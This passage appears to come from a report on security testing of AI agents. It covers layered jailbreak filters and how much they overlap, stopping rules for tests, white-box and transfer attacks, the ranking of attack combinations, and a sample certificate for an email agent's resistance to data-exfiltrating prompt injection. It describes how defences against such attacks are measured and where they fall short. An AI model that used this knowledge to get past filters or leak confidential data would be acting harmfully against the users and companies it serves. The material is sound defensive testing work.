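Removing any one filter weakens the defense only slightly, so the four overlap heavily in the attacks they block. Each filter alone cut attack success by between 15.8% and 70.8%. If the filters missed attacks independently, all four together would leave about 3% of the original success rate, but they left 12.4%. An operator who multiplied the separate results would have expected about a quarter as many successful attacks as there were, though this comparison is rough because the figures average over attacks that each had several attempts.

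Filters at different stages worked better together. The strongest combination used two filters on the prompt, a reminder to the model to behave responsibly, and three filters on the reply. It cut attack success by 97.4%, lowered the answer-quality score by 9.2% and added about two seconds to each reply. On two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cut attack success by 100% and 96.3%. It also raised their rejection rate on a set of harmless prompts from zero to about 8%.

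The order of defences can matter as well. Attack success fell by 21.9% when the reminder was added before the examples of refusals, and by 30.5% when it was added after them. Testers should therefore test the defences exactly as the operator will install them.

Luo and Han's best result still provides little evidence about how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows them. Every attack used a single prompt, and Luo and Han chose the attacks by how well they worked on undefended models. They acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They also chose the best defences at each stage before combining stages, so they might have discarded defences that work well only in combination.

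### When testing may stop

Testers usually check their results as they go, stop if they find something, and add more trials if the result is unclear. This is sensible, but it makes the usual statistics wrong, because every check is another chance for a false alarm.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *The Price of Peeking*, measured how repeated checking affects false alarms, using recordings of a chip running ML-KEM, the standardized version of Kyber. They gave the traces random labels, so any reported leak was false. A standard t-test raised a false alarm in 0% to 4.7% of runs, depending on the recording, when they checked it once at the end, and in 2.7% to 12.9% when they checked it after every 1,000 traces.

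Their solution, from a September 2026 study, is a test that remains valid however often the tester looks. It works like a series of bets:

1. The tester trains a simple model on separate traces to guess which of two groups a trace belongs to, then stops changing it.
2. The tester starts with one unit of play money and takes new traces in pairs.
3. Before each pair, the tester bets up to half the money that the model will rank the two traces correctly. If both come from the same group, no money changes hands.
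4. The tester reports a leak if the money ever reaches 20 units.

If there is no leak, the model's ranking is no better than a coin toss and the game is fair. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 5%, so the tester can check the results after every pair and stop at any time.

This freedom requires more traces. On recordings with added noise, the betting test needed 1.68 to 2.38 times as many as a comparable test with a fixed number of traces. But testers who don't know the leak's strength have to choose a large fixed number to be safe. On the original recordings, where the leaks were strong, the betting test typically stopped after 62 to 316 traces, or 2% to 8% of a budget of 4,096. All the recordings came from one unmasked device, so the savings could be very different on other devices.

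The test can end early if the agent fails but not if it passes, because failing to find a leak doesn't show that there is none. To pass the email agent early, testers would have to bet against a different statement, that an attack works at least 1% of the time. They could start with $1, multiply it by about 1.009 after every failed attack, and divide it by ten after every success. If the attack does work at least 1% of the time, the chance of ever reaching $20 is again at most 5%. With no successes, the money reaches $20 after 332 trials, compared with the 299 trials needed in a fixed plan that allows no successes. After one success, the testers could continue, but they would need 586 failed attacks in total.

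That option makes sense for minor harms. For a leaked password, one successful attack is enough for the agent to fail. The developer can fix the agent, but the testers must then start again on the new version. If they restarted the count after each successful attack without a fix, an agent that fails 1% of the time would have about a 40% chance of a clean run of 300 within ten tries.

The adaptive teams need a simpler rule. They stop when they have a working attack or have used up their budget.

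### Access to the model's internals

Testers who see only the agent's messages have what Hong and colleagues call black-box access. Grey-box access adds limited signals, such as the probability of each word. White-box access includes the model's parameters and the gradients that show how a small change to the input would affect its output.

More access to a model makes stronger attacks possible. With the model's output probabilities, a program can rank refused requests by how close they came to succeeding, and gradients allow attacks like some of those Nasr and colleagues used.

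Attacks built on one model are an unreliable way to test another. Luo and Han developed attacks using the internals of Vicuna and Llama 2. One method achieved 93% and 97% of the harmful goals on those models, and 94% on GPT-3.5, but only 13% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4. As with the replayed attacks, the low figures don't prove that the last two models are more secure, but a tester with access to their internals could find out whether they are.

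The email agent's claim excludes attackers with white-box access, but white-box tests are still useful because an outsider with only black-box access may eventually find the weaknesses they reveal by trial and error. If the developer won't give outside testers white-box access, it can run the tests itself while they watch.

Testers with access to a model's internals can also see which parts of it their tests have reached. *RACC* (2026) uses a sample of harmful prompts to find how a model represents dangerous topics internally, then measures how well a set of tests covers those representations. This could reveal that 1,000 differently worded prompts all activate much the same representations. But high coverage isn't evidence of security. Wan and Wang cite earlier work in which tests that activated more of a neural network weren't necessarily better at finding defects.

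### When full coverage costs too much

No real budget could pay for the full grid, but the other tests are affordable. The one-at-a-time tests, the pair design and a minimal design for all triples would take about 61,000 trials, or roughly $3,000 at five cents each. Five teams of skilled attackers working for two weeks at $100 an hour per team would cost $40,000, so cutting the combination tests would save little.

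Large systems have more factors and slower trials, so testers will have to choose which tests to run. They can rank tests by the likely harm of a missed flaw and by how much they expect to learn. In the statistical model that Stanford AIMS Lab uses, the information from a test is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the system resists. An attack with an even chance of success is therefore about 25 times as informative as one that works 1% of the time.

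Information alone is a poor guide to choosing tests, however, because a 1% chance of leaking every password matters more than a 50% chance of a rude reply. One simple score multiplies the chance that a test will find a new flaw by the harm the flaw could do. A test with a 2% chance of finding a flaw that could do $1 million of harm scores $20,000, and one with a 50% chance of finding a flaw that could do $1,000 of harm scores $500. These estimates will be rough, but they only need to be good enough to rank the tests sensibly.

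Past results can improve the order in which combinations are tested. Wan and Wang ranked their combinations by how often each had made other models fail. With 25 tests per question, this ranking found about 80% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models, while the covering arrays found at most 57%. With ten tests, it found about 70%, while testing the strongest damage first found about 30%. Building the ranking from scratch would take more than 300,000 calls to other models, so it makes sense mainly for a developer who already has those results.

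Fast screening can also save money. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a check for image classifiers that is about 30 times faster than a standard attack and flags the systems that need closer testing. Researchers had validated it only on one older type of image network, so an email agent would need its own version.

Any ranking of combinations can be wrong, and an attacker may try the ones it ranks too low. Testers should therefore spend part of the budget, perhaps a tenth, on combinations chosen at random.

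### A model claim

Suppose the company pays for the one-at-a-time tests, the pair design and five teams. It can't afford to test every triple, so it covers all 500 triples among the four factors it considers most dangerous, which takes 125 tests. No attack succeeds. The certificate could then read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | In our tests, version 4.1 of the agent, with all four defences on, did not send confidential data out of the company in response to emails from an outsider. This certificate covers attacks on one mailbox and no other kind of harm. |
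| Attack budget | The attacker may send five emails after two weeks of practice on a copy of the agent. They know the defences and may use any public tool, but have no access to the model's internals. Five teams used the full two weeks. |
| Coverage | We tested all 40 settings of eight listed factors, all 700 pairs of settings, and all 500 triples among four of the factors. |
| Detection power | For each combination we tested, we had a 95% chance of detecting an attack that works at least once in 100 attempts. We found 18 of 20 planted flaws, including eight of the ten that needed two conditions. |
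| Known gaps | We did not systematically test the other 6,500 triples or any larger combinations. We did not test attacks on several mailboxes, instructions that stay in the agent's memory for more than a week, or backdoors from the model's training. Channels missing from our list remain untested. |
| Expiry | This certificate expires on May 31, 2027. It ends sooner if the model, a defence, a tool or a channel changes, or if anyone demonstrates a successful attack within the stated budget. |
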